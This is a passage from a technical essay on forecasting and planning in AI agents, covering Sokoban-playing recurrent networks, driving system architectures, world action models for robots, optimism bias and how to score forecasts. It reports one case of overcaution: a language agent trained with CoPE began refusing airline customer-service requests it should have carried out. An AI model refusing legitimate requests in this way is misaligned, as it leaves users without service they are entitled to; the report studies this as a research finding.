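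The loss may be one reason Rhinehart found the predictions hard to interpret. A squared error is smallest when the decoder predicts the average of the possible futures. If an oncoming car is equally likely to stop at the line or to be ten metres past it, the best prediction is five metres past it, where the car will almost never be. Rhinehart also tried a version of φ that included squares and products of the observations, which would show how widely the futures spread. It raised the average score on one balancing task by about 5 per cent, but did worse than the simpler version at pure prediction. With either version, the decoder predicts what will happen as the policy carries on as usual, not what would happen if the policy acted differently.

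### Extra computation in the DRC

The DRC shows how capable a policy can become when trained without any forecasting loss. Its layers are ConvLSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. At every update, a layer combines each square's numbers with those of neighbouring squares. Each update also uses a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can affect one another sooner.

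DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs all of them N times, called ticks, before each move. In the main version, DRC(3,3), all three layers receive the encoded picture of the board at every tick, and each layer passes its output to the one above. The top layer's output returns to the bottom layer for the next tick. Every tick uses the same weights, so the network performs nine layer updates per move with the weights of three layers. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue a computation it has begun. After the last tick, a final stage converts the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

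Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved in the easiest of three sets.

| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | generic, recurrent | 80% | 99% |
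| ResNet | generic, not recurrent | 14% | 96% |
| I2A | runs forward simulations | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | structured like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | structured like a dynamic-programming algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The generic networks outperformed those with a planning algorithm built into their structure, although I2A had reached 90 per cent in its original paper under different training conditions. The DRC also performed well on levels unlike its training data. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for a version with one layer and one tick. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, DRC agents also outperform MuZero, an explicit planner, at Sokoban.

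Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger, nine-layer DRC solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

High scores alone don't show that a network plans, since the ResNet reached 96 per cent without any recurrence. Guez and colleagues therefore tested whether the DRC benefited from extra computation before its first move. They forced trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept updating its memory. The agents solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve this way. The board and the weights were unchanged, so fixed learned reactions should have produced the same moves. The improvement suggests that the network was still working on a solution when it would otherwise have had to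 move.

It doesn't show what kind of computation the network was doing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar gain, 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. On levels where placing the first box could block the rest, the agent pushed that box about four steps too early unless it had extra time. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before a move it couldn't undo. To test whether this "pacing" gained it time, the researchers trained an agent that could stand still for a slightly smaller penalty than moving. This agent spent the same number of steps in such cycles but stood still for more of them, as expected if the walking itself served no purpose.

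Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that the network generates several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in that conclusion. The network didn't benefit more from thinking time when a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. It may instead improve a single plan step by step. Researchers have to look inside the network with probes to learn more.

Sokoban is also much easier to plan in than traffic, because the whole board is visible, the rules never vary and nobody else moves. The agent can pace for six steps with almost no penalty. A car that needed extra computation at a junction would face the same delay that counts against explicit planners.

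### Driving systems in use

Car and software companies disagree about how far to take the single policy. Most public information about their designs comes from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in the designs they chose. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

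Tesla started with a modular design. Elluswamy said at a conference that this had been "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). He later said that Tesla's network can learn subtle value judgements (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). His reason mainly concerns the planner's objective. It is hard to specify, for instance, how much delay is worth accepting to give a cyclist more room. A company could learn that trade-off from human driving and still keep a readable forecast.

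Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. That may be true, but the maze experiments suggested the opposite.

Wayve's network is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that engineers can adapt to several tasks. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a foundation model for driving called Alpamayo, and Mercedes is to be the first carmaker to use it. The term applies whether or not a system outputs a forecast, and Waymo uses it for a model that does.

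In Waymo's design, the components pass learned vectors to one another, and training errors flow back through the whole system. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that other software can check. Its last component predicts how other road users will behave and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks the path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as an AI-based system that tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo uses this layer because people can't easily understand how a pure end-to-end network makes its decisions.

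This design addresses much of the problem of lost information. If the pale object on the motorway crumples, a learned vector can carry that fact to the part of the model that plans the car's path, even though the readable output still lists only an object and its path. But the car may then respond to something that isn't in any readable output.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, keeps more of the traditional division. Its *Compound AI* (2025) says that the company develops perception, planning and actuation independently, and uses a set of safety principles, called RSS, that engineers wrote down so that the system doesn't have to learn them. The company says this structure keeps its systems stable and interpretable. In January 2026 its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, revealed another layer, which interprets context and runs more slowly than the layer that computes paths.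 Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes the aim as separating fast, safety-critical decisions from slower reasoning. Waymo makes a similar division because it finds models that combine vision and language too slow for real-time control. Both companies accept that delay matters, but they respond by dividing the system according to speed.

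There is little outside evidence on which design is safer. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its operating scale. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives figures for the systems Waymo tried. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

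Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million driverless miles. Even if outsiders confirmed that figure, it would be weak evidence about which architecture is safer, because Waymo's cars also have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. A fair comparison would test the two designs with the same sensors on the same roads.

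### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a car driven by a single policy hits a loose tyre on the motorway. The network may have mistaken the tyre for a bag and so misjudged the future, or it may have recognised the tyre and given too little weight to the damage. Its output was "hold speed" either way. Engineers would want more images of debris to fix the first fault, and a different reward or different examples of good driving to fix the second. If they can't tell which fault it was, they can add examples of cars braking for tyres and retrain, but the new policy may then brake for bags as well.

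This is the main criticism of the design, and Elluswamy concedes part of it in the remark about debugging. GM's *Compound AI*, written in support of its own hybrid design, argues that introspection and validation remain difficult even in improved end-to-end systems.

One reply is to add output heads, small extra layers that turn the network's features into a readable forecast. They take little compute, and engineers can compare their predictions with what happens next. But the part of the network that chooses the action may rely on different features. Suppose two internal numbers, u and v, both normally rise when an object looks solid. The forecast head reads u, and the action depends on v. On a wet night, a tyre in the road raises u but not v, so the display shows a solid object while the car drives on. An engineer would conclude that the policy detected the tyre but gave it too little weight,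 when the feature that determines the action had not responded to it at all. A head also reports only the fields its designers chose, so it has the same gaps as an interface, but here the gaps limit only what the inspector can see, not the information available to the car.

Simulation can better separate the two faults. An engineer can replace the tyre with a bag and leave everything else the same. If the car reacts identically, it probably can't tell them apart. If it slows down more for the tyre but still too little, it is more likely weighing the risks badly. The engineer can also remove the car behind to see whether the risk of being hit from the rear affects the braking. Neither test requires access to the network's internals. Waymo (2026) has introduced a generative simulator that can produce camera images and laser scans of rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

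Simulated tests cover only the situations that the engineers or the generator produce. They also depend on a forecast, because the simulator has to predict how other drivers will react. Waymo says its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving are all built on the same foundation model. If that model wrongly predicted that oncoming drivers would yield, the simulated drivers might yield too, and the critic might approve a turn across their path. Waymo also says that no amount of simulation can replace fully driverless experience.

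An independent check on the path can stop a dangerous plan even if no one knows why the policy proposed it. But to judge the risk of a collision, the checker needs an estimate of where other road users will be, so the system again needs part of the separate forecast. In Waymo's 2025 description, the component that generates the car's path also supplies signals for validating it, so a mistake in that component could affect both the path and the check.

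## The case for generating the future and the action together

An output head can display a forecast that has little to do with the action. Supporters of joint generation hope to avoid this by training one network to generate the predicted future and the action as one output. The user can see what the network predicts for the robot or car, and designers don't have to decide what information should pass between a forecaster and a planner. Supporters also argue that predicting and acting require much of the same knowledge. For example, a robot that can predict how a shoelace moves when pulled has learned part of how to untie it.

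### Learning to act from video

Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, which engineers build by taking a model trained on still images and text and training it further to output motor commands. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that these models have learned a lot about what objects are but little about how they move. Such a model can get a robot to carry a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, but not to untie a shoelace if its robot data contain no example. World action models instead start from a video generator, which has already learned from web video how objects tend to move.

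Joint training also makes more recordings useful. A world action model can learn from a video of a person folding a shirt by predicting its frames, even though the video contains no motor commands. A policy that learns only from pairs of images and motor commands can't use that video. Ye and colleagues found that adding either 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of a different robot raised their model's progress on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42 per cent of its earlier level.

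### Two factorisations

A world action model has a distribution p(f, a | s) over future frames f and a block of actions a, given the situation s (the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction). There are two main ways to sample from this distribution.

The first approach is to sample the future frames f and the actions a together. Most of these models use diffusion, which starts with random noise in place of the output and removes the noise in steps. At every step, the network can use the rough version of the frames to improve the actions, and vice versa. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) calls this approach joint prediction.

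The second way is to generate the future first and infer the action from it:

p(f, a | s) = p(f | s) × p(a | s, f).

The last factor is called inverse dynamics, because ordinary dynamics goes from an action to its result. If the generated frames show the gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, the inverse dynamics model outputs motor commands that would have that effect. *Kairos* (2026) uses the term "cascaded" for models that work in these two stages. As *WAMJET* (2026) points out, the probability of an action is then an average over imagined futures:

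p(a | s) = Σ_f p(f | s) × p(a | s, f).

Suppose the robot can reach round a vase on the left or the right, and the video model gives each a probability of one half. Once the video model has generated a future in which the robot reaches round the left, the inverse dynamics model outputs that movement. A policy that output the average of the two movements would hit the vase. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which a policy trained to give a single best guess often reached between two sweets instead of towards one. But a policy can also avoid the problem by sampling its actions, without generating any future.

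Some models let the engineer choose which part to supply and which to generate. *HWAM* (2026) describes Unified World Models, which have separate noise settings for frames and actions. If the engineer supplies a clean action and noisy frames, the network predicts what the action will lead to. With clean frames and noisy actions, it acts as an inverse dynamics model, and it can also serve as a policy or a plain video generator. An inspector could use the first setting to predict the result of an action the robot would never choose.

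### DreamZero and Cosmos Policy

DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues built at Nvidia, outputs video and actions together in short blocks. On a two-armed robot, each block contains 48 motor commands and covers 1.6 seconds. Ye and colleagues write the model's distribution as video prediction multiplied by inverse dynamics, but they train a single network for both. *Is the Future Compatible?* classes it as a hybrid that predicts jointly in training and relies implicitly on inverse dynamics in use. After each block, real camera images replace the predicted frames in the model's memory, so video errors don't build up from one block to the next.

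Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on ten tasks that were not in its training data, such as ironing and shaking hands. It completed 39.5 per cent of the work on average, compared with 16.3 per cent for the best vision-language-action model. The two models also started from different pretrained networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating a future.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the video it generated. The robot carried out the movement shown in the video even when it was wrong. This is encouraging for oversight, because someone who watched the video in advance could have noticed the mistake. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) automates a similar check by keeping the predicted frames, each of which shows the state the robot should have reached by a given step.

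Making the model faster can make this kind of check harder. An unoptimised DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce a block of actions, far too slow for a robot that has to react. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly with a version that removes the noise in one step instead of four. This version learns to compute clean actions while the frames are still noisy, so a person may not be able to read the frames the robot acts on.

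Cosmos Policy, from Nvidia and Stanford, is a smaller model that outputs three things: a block of actions, the state at the end of that block, and a value. The predicted state consists of camera images and joint positions for one moment, so the user gets a snapshot and no video. The model can produce all three at once or in order, as

p(a | s) × p(f | s, a) × p(V | s, a, f).

In this order the future is a consequence of the action, whereas in DreamZero's formula the action is inferred from the future. When Cosmos Policy runs as a direct policy, the robot needs only the actions, so the software can discard the other two outputs.

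The knowledge shared by prediction and action seems to come largely from the video generator. Removing the extra training targets, so that the policy learned only actions, lowered its average success rate by 1.5 percentage points, while starting from random weights instead of the pretrained video model lowered it by 3.9 points.

Cosmos Policy can also plan by sampling several blocks of actions, predicting the state and value that would follow each, and executing the block with the highest predicted value. At first its predictions weren't good enough, because it had learned mainly from successful demonstrations. In one example, it didn't predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. After the researchers trained the predictor on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, planning raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, though each decision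 took about five seconds.

Joint models are now also competitive on long tasks. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, describe a system that removes noise from future frames and actions together. It came second in a contest of 100 simulated household tasks, with a full success rate of 41.2 per cent. They also gave it a separate progress estimator and extra training for particular skills, so the result can't be credited to joint generation alone. According to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, a survey of about a hundred papers found no controlled comparison of the architectures and no measure of whether the imagined future and the executed movement are causally consistent. One model, Fast-WAM, learns from video but doesn't generate any when it runs.

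### UniAD and Policy World Model

In driving, UniAD (2023) was an influential step towards joint models. It is one of the "serial" systems described earlier. Its perception, prediction and planning modules are trained together, but an engineer can still read its forecast for other road users.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Forecasting to Planning*, go further with Policy World Model, a single network that generates a future and then a path. They first trained it to predict the next frames of 1,747 hours of front-camera video, with no record of steering or braking. They then trained it to plan in three stages. The network writes a short description of the scene, generates the next ten or so frames, and computes the car's path from the description and the frames. The distribution is the second factorisation again:

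p(frames | past frames) × p(path | past frames, future frames).

The network represents each frame with only 28 tokens, the units it generates, so that it can generate a future quickly. A decoder can turn the tokens into pictures if somebody wants to look at them.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, and how often the planned path would have hit something. The last two columns are for versions that also received the car's own speed and motion.

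| System | Distance | Collisions | Distance, with own motion | Collisions, with own motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 0.46 m | 0.37% |
| Policy World Model | 0.78 m | 0.07% | 0.41 m | 0.04% |

Policy World Model had the lowest collision rate of the systems compared on nuScenes. But UniAD's figures on that test fell by half when it received data about its own motion, which contain no information about other road users. Zhao and colleagues note that the simple scenes in nuScenes lead systems to rely on such data, so a good score is only weak evidence of good forecasting. On NAVSIM, a harder benchmark, Policy World Model scored 88.1 with one camera, the same as a system with several cameras and a laser scanner. Human drivers scored 94.8. Other road users don't react to the planned path in either test.

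The more informative experiments varied the number of frames the network generated. The collision rate on nuScenes was 0.13 per cent with no frames and 0.07 per cent with ten. Generating the ten frames took an extra quarter of a second. Fifteen frames did slightly worse than ten, probably because frames further ahead are less accurate. On NAVSIM, the version with ten frames left more time before possible collisions but made a little less progress along the route, so forecasting seems to have made the car more cautious.

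Without the earlier training on video, forecasts were poor and generating them made planning worse. The version that generated ten frames had a collision rate of 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the version that generated none. This suggests that the path depended on the frames, or at least that learning to generate them interfered with learning to plan. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because Zhao and colleagues trained the versions separately.

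### A language agent that forecasts its own actions

Language agents use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping on a website. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present CoPE, a method that trains one model to choose its next action and to forecast its own next few actions rather than the environment. They argue that the next web page is a poor training target because it is long and mostly irrelevant to the decision, whereas the next action is short.

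The model uses the same weights to act and to forecast its actions. Given the history of a task, it outputs an action. If the history ends with an added instruction to forecast, it outputs a sequence of three actions without seeing what happens between them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model for completed tasks, and a second loss trains the forecast on the actions it took in successful attempts. The agent does not forecast when it is running, so the method adds no delay.

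Acting and forecasting are therefore two distributions, even though they share every weight. One reason is simply that the instruction changes the model's input. The training data matter more for anyone who wants to read the forecast. Because the forecaster learns only from successes, its target is

p(actions | h, success) ∝ p(actions | h) × p(success | h, actions),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an agent starts with a search in 60 per cent of its attempts and succeeds in 20 per cent of those. In the other 40 per cent it starts by reading the instructions, and then it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 12 successes begin with a search and 36 with the instructions. A perfectly trained forecaster gives "read the instructions" a probability of 75 per cent, although the agent does so only 40 per cent of the time. The forecast describes how the agent behaves when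 things go well.

As a training method, CoPE worked on most of the benchmarks. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without forecasts, it raised the success rate from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent on simulated science experiments and from 64.5 to 77.0 per cent on online shopping. It also did better than a method that predicts the environment's next observation, which reached 67.5 and 71.5 per cent. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues used forecasts to re-rank the candidate actions of an agent trained without forecasts. This raised the agent's success rate from 69 to 72 per cent. The same procedure didn't help the CoPE agent, which suggests that its policy already contained the information. These figures all measure task success, but a user who wanted to rely on the forecast would also need to know how often the agent does what it forecast.

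On airline customer service, CoPE reduced the success rate from 26.2 to 16.2 per cent, and Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the selection of successes. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks, the right response is to leave the database unchanged, usually by refusing a request. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52 per cent of these tasks and 8.9 per cent of the others, so about 78 per cent of its successes came from leaving the database unchanged. The forecaster learned to predict refusals, and through the shared weights the agent began to refuse requests it should have carried out.

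### Optimism bias

Selecting for success causes a more dangerous error when success depends on someone else. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 episodes at the junction with the oncoming driver. The car turned in 500 and waited in the other 500. The other driver yielded in 450 of the 500 turns. If a completed turn scores +1 and a collision scores −99, the expected score for turning is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9.0. Waiting scores 0, so the car should wait.

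A joint sequence model treats each episode as one string made up of the situation, the car's action, the other driver's response and the reward. If it has learned the data perfectly, its samples show a turn with a yielding driver 45 per cent of the time, a turn with a driver who doesn't yield 5 per cent of the time, and a wait 50 per cent of the time. These frequencies are correct. But the company wants good driving, so it asks the model for an episode with a high reward. The only episodes that scored +1 are the 450 turns in which the other driver yielded. The model therefore outputs a turn, and the future it displays contains a driver who yields:

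p(yield | turn, reward = +1) = 1, although p(yield | turn) = 0.9.

If the car makes 1,000 such turns, the display will show a safe turn every time, but about 100 drivers won't yield, and the total score will be about −9,000.

Asking the model for a high reward selects both the car's action, which the car controls, and the other driver's response, which it doesn't. *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Villaflor, 2024) calls this optimism bias. More data won't remove the bias, because it doesn't come from an error in fitting the data.

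Villaflor finds the bias in two well-known methods. Decision Transformer takes a target reward as input and outputs the actions that accompanied such rewards in the data. Trajectory Transformer generates many possible sequences and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. In his example, one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 and another gives 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. Both methods choose the first action because it can lead to 10, even though its average reward is 0 and the second's is 5. He also cites work on chess in which the planner MuZero treated its opponent as an unknown part of the environment, and its playing strength fell catastrophically.

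World action models are open to the same error even if nobody asks them for a reward. If engineers train one only on successful demonstrations, they have already selected for good outcomes. Removing the 50 failed turns from the recordings would leave 450 turns, and the other driver yields in all of them. The early version of Cosmos Policy, which didn't predict losing its grip on the bag, seems to have had this problem. Generating the future first may make it worse. An inverse dynamics model can infer how to steer from frames in which the other car has stopped and the junction is clear, but no steering command will make the other driver stop.

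### Separating the agent's choices from the environment

Villaflor's remedy is to learn the agent's choices and the environment's variation separately. His Separated Latent Trajectory Transformer, or SPLT, has a policy model that generates the car's actions and a world model that generates everything else. Each model receives a code of up to four binary digits, which allows at most 16 codes per model. During training, encoders learn to assign codes that help the two models reconstruct recorded drives. The policy codes are meant to represent intentions, such as following closely or keeping a distance, and the world codes are meant to represent possibilities, such as another car turning or going straight.

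When it plans, SPLT combines every policy code with every world code, which gives at most 256 simulated futures. If Rᵢⱼ is the predicted return for policy code i and world code j, it chooses

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ,

the policy with the best worst case. It then executes the first action and plans again. At the junction, the worst case is −99 for turning and 0 for waiting, so the car waits.

Villaflor first tested SPLT on a simple problem in which a car follows another that either brakes hard at the last moment or speeds away, with equal probability and no warning. The score is the distance travelled, minus 100 points for a crash. He then used two benchmarks in the CARLA simulator: NoCrash, with dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, and Leaderboard, which includes lane changes and has a driving score that accounts for collisions and traffic offences.

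| Method | Following: score | Following: success | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% | 99.7% | 52.4 |
| Imitation of the recorded driving | 58.0 | 100% | 97.7% | 46.4 |
| Decision Transformer, highest reward in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% | 93.0% | 41.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 87.0% | 42.3 |

The bias is clearest in a test where Decision Transformer, asked for the highest reward in the data, crashed every time the car in front braked. SPLT never crashed and scored almost the same as the best controller used to collect the data (78.6). Villaflor raised Decision Transformer's score to 73.4 by adjusting the target reward by hand, but found the best target arbitrary and hard to estimate in advance.

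The evidence from Leaderboard is weaker. A hand-adjusted Decision Transformer scored 51.0, which differs from SPLT's score by much less than scores vary between training runs. The autopilot that recorded the data scored 84.6, far above all the learned methods.

SPLT's planning rule also doesn't use probabilities. If the oncoming driver yielded 99.5 per cent of the time, turning would have an expected score of 0.50, but the car would still wait as long as one world code represented a driver who doesn't yield. If no code did, the car would turn without accounting for that possibility. 16 codes can't cover every rare event on a road. A planner with calibrated probabilities could use the expected score instead.

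The separation doesn't require two networks. A joint model can achieve it if it represents p(future | situation, action) and the planner fixes the action before sampling futures. The planner must then count the bad futures as well as the good ones. Cosmos Policy's planner fixes the action first, predicts three futures for it and makes five value estimates for each future. If most of the 15 estimates indicate success, it averages only those. This makes sense when the outlying estimates are errors. But at the junction, even with a perfect forecast and perfect value estimates, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least two of the three futures would show the driver yielding, and the planner would then score the turn at +1 instead of −9.0.

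## How to test a forecast of events that the agent influences

A planner can misuse even a perfect forecast, so engineers need a way to test the forecast by itself. If the forecaster is separate from the planner, they can run it on the start of each recorded drive and compare its output with what happened next. This open-loop test works well for events the car can't affect, such as a train passing a level crossing. It works less well for an oncoming driver, who may yield because of something the car did.

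### Scoring against one outcome

Each recording shows one outcome, even if several were possible. One recording of a driver yielding can't show whether the probability of yielding was 0.95 or 0.995, so engineers have to combine scores from many scenes.

A common score is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened. For example, one forecaster might always give a probability of 0.95 that a driver will yield, and another might always give 0.995. Each driver who yields adds −0.051 to the first forecaster's score and −0.005 to the second's. Each driver who fails to yield adds −3.0 and −5.3, respectively. If 50 drivers in 1,000 fail to yield, the totals are −198.5 and −269.7, so the first forecaster scores higher. If only 5 fail, the totals are −66.0 and −31.5, so the second scores higher. On average, a forecaster scores best by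 giving the true probabilities.

The log-likelihood can rank two forecasters on the same data, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough. For paths, it is calculated from a probability density, so its value depends on the units. Giving positions in centimetres instead of metres lowers it by about 4.6 per coordinate.

Calibration is easier to interpret, because it compares the stated probabilities with observed frequencies. But a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Suppose half of oncoming drivers are looking at the car and fail to yield 1 per cent of the time, while the other half are looking elsewhere and fail 9 per cent of the time. A forecaster that gives 5 per cent for everyone is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 1 or 9 per cent depending on where the driver is looking. The second forecaster has the higher log-likelihood, at −0.179 per turn compared with −0.199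 for the first.

Many researchers instead draw sample paths from the forecaster and measure their distance from the path the vehicle took. Rhinehart criticises the two usual versions. The first averages the squared distance over all samples, so a forecaster scores best by predicting the mean of the possible futures, as with the loss of his observation-predicting decoder. Suppose a car at a fork is equally likely to end up five metres to the left or right of the divider. A correct forecaster draws half its samples on each side, so half are ten metres off and its mean squared error is 50. A forecaster that always predicts the midpoint, where the car would hit the divider, has a lower error of 25.

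The second version scores only the best of K samples, where K is often 12. This stops penalising the correct forecaster for its variety, but it hides bad samples. If only a quarter of a forecaster's samples are sensible, a batch of 12 still has a 97 per cent chance of including a sensible one. The score is also a poor measure of whether the forecaster's probabilities are right. If 95 per cent of drivers yield, a forecaster that wrongly gives yielding and not yielding equal chances will do better on best-of-12 than one that gives the correct 95 per cent, because its samples nearly always include both outcomes.

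The choice of score made a large difference in Rhinehart's experiments on recorded driving in California. He compared a simple forecaster, which spreads its probability around a single path, with a recurrent network that can represent several paths. The two had similar mean squared errors (11.66 and 11.25) but very different best-of-12 errors (4.95 and 1.53) and log-likelihoods (−1.6 and 70.2).

Log-likelihood also penalizes implausible samples only lightly. If half of a forecaster's samples drive into a wall, the probability it gives to real paths falls only by half, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 per scene. Rhinehart therefore adds a second score that measures how plausible the forecaster's own samples are. He compares the two scores to recall and precision in classification. The second score requires estimating the plausibility of paths that nobody drove. To do this, he trained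 a simple map of where cars tend to go, and he concedes that the method was somewhat heuristic.

### How much data a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 per cent chance of a failure to yield on each of 1,000 turns, and 12 drivers fail to yield. If the forecast were calibrated, we would expect about 5 failures, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 190, so the forecast is probably too optimistic. The conclusion would be much weaker if the engineers had tested 200 junctions and picked the worst, since about one of them would look this bad by luck.

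Testing forecasts of rare events takes far more data. If the true failure rate is p and the turns are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 turns without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. To support a forecast of one in a million, they would need about three million turns without a failure.

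The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 turns were in heavy rain, the upper bound on the failure rate in heavy rain is about 1 in 100. And turns are seldom fully independent, because the same drivers use the same junction every morning.

### Forecasting several cars together

More data wouldn't fix a score computed separately for each road user. Rhinehart shows this with a toy problem in which a robot car and a human driver meet at a junction. The human drives straight for four time steps, then turns left or continues straight with equal probability. The robot tries to go straight but gives way if the human turns in front of it.

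He trained two forecasters on this behaviour. One predicts each car's path while ignoring the other's future path. The other, called ESP, builds both paths together, one step at a time, so that each car's next position can depend on where both cars have just been. Crashes occurred in 50.8 per cent of the first model's forecasts and 1.17 per cent of ESP's. The first model can correctly give the human a 50 per cent chance of turning and the robot a 50 per cent chance of giving way, but if it draws the two choices independently, half of its samples will combine choices that never occur together.

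Rhinehart notes that both models fit the data closely, as measured by likelihood. In theory, treating the two choices as independent halves the probability of each scene, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.69. Each scene has 80 coordinates (20 steps for two cars in two dimensions), so the drop is less than 0.01 per coordinate. The measured difference was larger, 0.054, but an engineer would hardly guess from that number alone that one model forecast a crash in half the scenes.

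### Forecasts given the robot's goal

To choose between turning and waiting, a planner needs a forecast for each. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) puts the question as what another driver will do if the car takes a given action. It measures the influence of one vehicle on another by how far the forecast moves when the first vehicle's path is known:

Σ p(f | a) log [p(f | a) / p(f)],

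where a is the first vehicle's path and the sum runs over the second vehicle's futures f. If an oncoming driver has a 50 per cent chance of slowing down overall and a 90 per cent chance if the car turns, the influence is 0.37. It would be zero if the forecast stayed at 50 per cent.

Rhinehart built such a forecaster on top of ESP and first published it as *PRECOG* (2019). ESP gives every car its own random numbers at every step to represent the driver's unknown choices. PRECOG searches for values of the robot's numbers that are likely to take the robot to a stated goal, given the average behaviour of the other drivers. It then fixes those values and draws the other drivers' numbers at random, so their simulated paths can respond to the robot's.

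Rhinehart tested whether giving the model the goal improved its four-second forecasts on nuScenes, the set of recorded drives. The errors below are squared distances for the best of 12 joint samples. The "robot" is the car that recorded the drive.

| Forecast for | Two cars, no goal | Two cars, with goal | Five cars, no goal | Five cars, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 1.094 | 0.514 | 2.921 | 2.508 |
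| The robot | 0.955 | 0.158 | 1.861 | 0.149 |
| The nearest other car | 1.233 | 0.871 | 2.369 | 2.324 |

The robot's own error was bound to fall, because Rhinehart used its true final position as the goal. The fall for the other car, from 1.233 to 0.871, is more interesting. Rhinehart takes it as evidence that the model captures interaction, but it could also happen without the robot influencing anyone. Suppose both cars slow down for the same red light. A forecaster can learn from recordings that when one car slows, the other usually does too. Telling it that the robot will stop will then improve its forecast for the other car, even though neither driver reacted to the other. The influence measure above would also be greater than zero in this case.

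The scoring rule may also account for some of the gain. Without the goal, the best of the 12 samples is a compromise between the two cars. With the goal, all 12 samples are nearly right about the robot, so the best one is whichever is most accurate for the other car. The other car's error would therefore fall even if the two cars did not influence each other. In scenes with five cars, where this effect should be weaker, the nearest car's error fell by only 0.045, much less than the standard error of the figure with or without the goal.

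Most forecasters still don't take the car's plan as an input. According to *INTERACT* (2026), this is one reason accurate forecasters have only marginally improved planning around other drivers. The paper adapts an existing forecaster, which builds paths step by step, so that engineers can supply the car's path without retraining it.

### Contingency planning

In the thesis, Rhinehart used conditional forecasts only on recordings. In *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), Rhinehart, He and colleagues let a planner based on a version of ESP drive a simulated car. The planner chooses a policy for the next few seconds instead of a fixed path, so the car can edge into the junction, see whether the oncoming driver yields, and then turn or wait.

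In the earlier example of a driver who yields 90 per cent of the time, turning had an expected score of −9.0 and waiting scored 0. Edging forward and turning only if the driver yields would have an expected score of 0.9, if edging forward is safe and doesn't lower the score.

Rhinehart and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of planner that commit to a path. One looks for a single path that suits all the likely behaviour of the other driver and ignores how the car affects that behaviour. They call it underconfident because it tends to stay outside the junction until everybody else has gone. The other chooses the most favourable combination of paths for both cars, as if it controlled both. They call it overconfident because it relies on the other driver yielding, like the methods with optimism bias.

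The test covered three manoeuvres in the CARLA simulator, each with 30 trials at locations not used in training. A trial counted as a near-expert success if the car finished as quickly as an expert would, without a near-collision.

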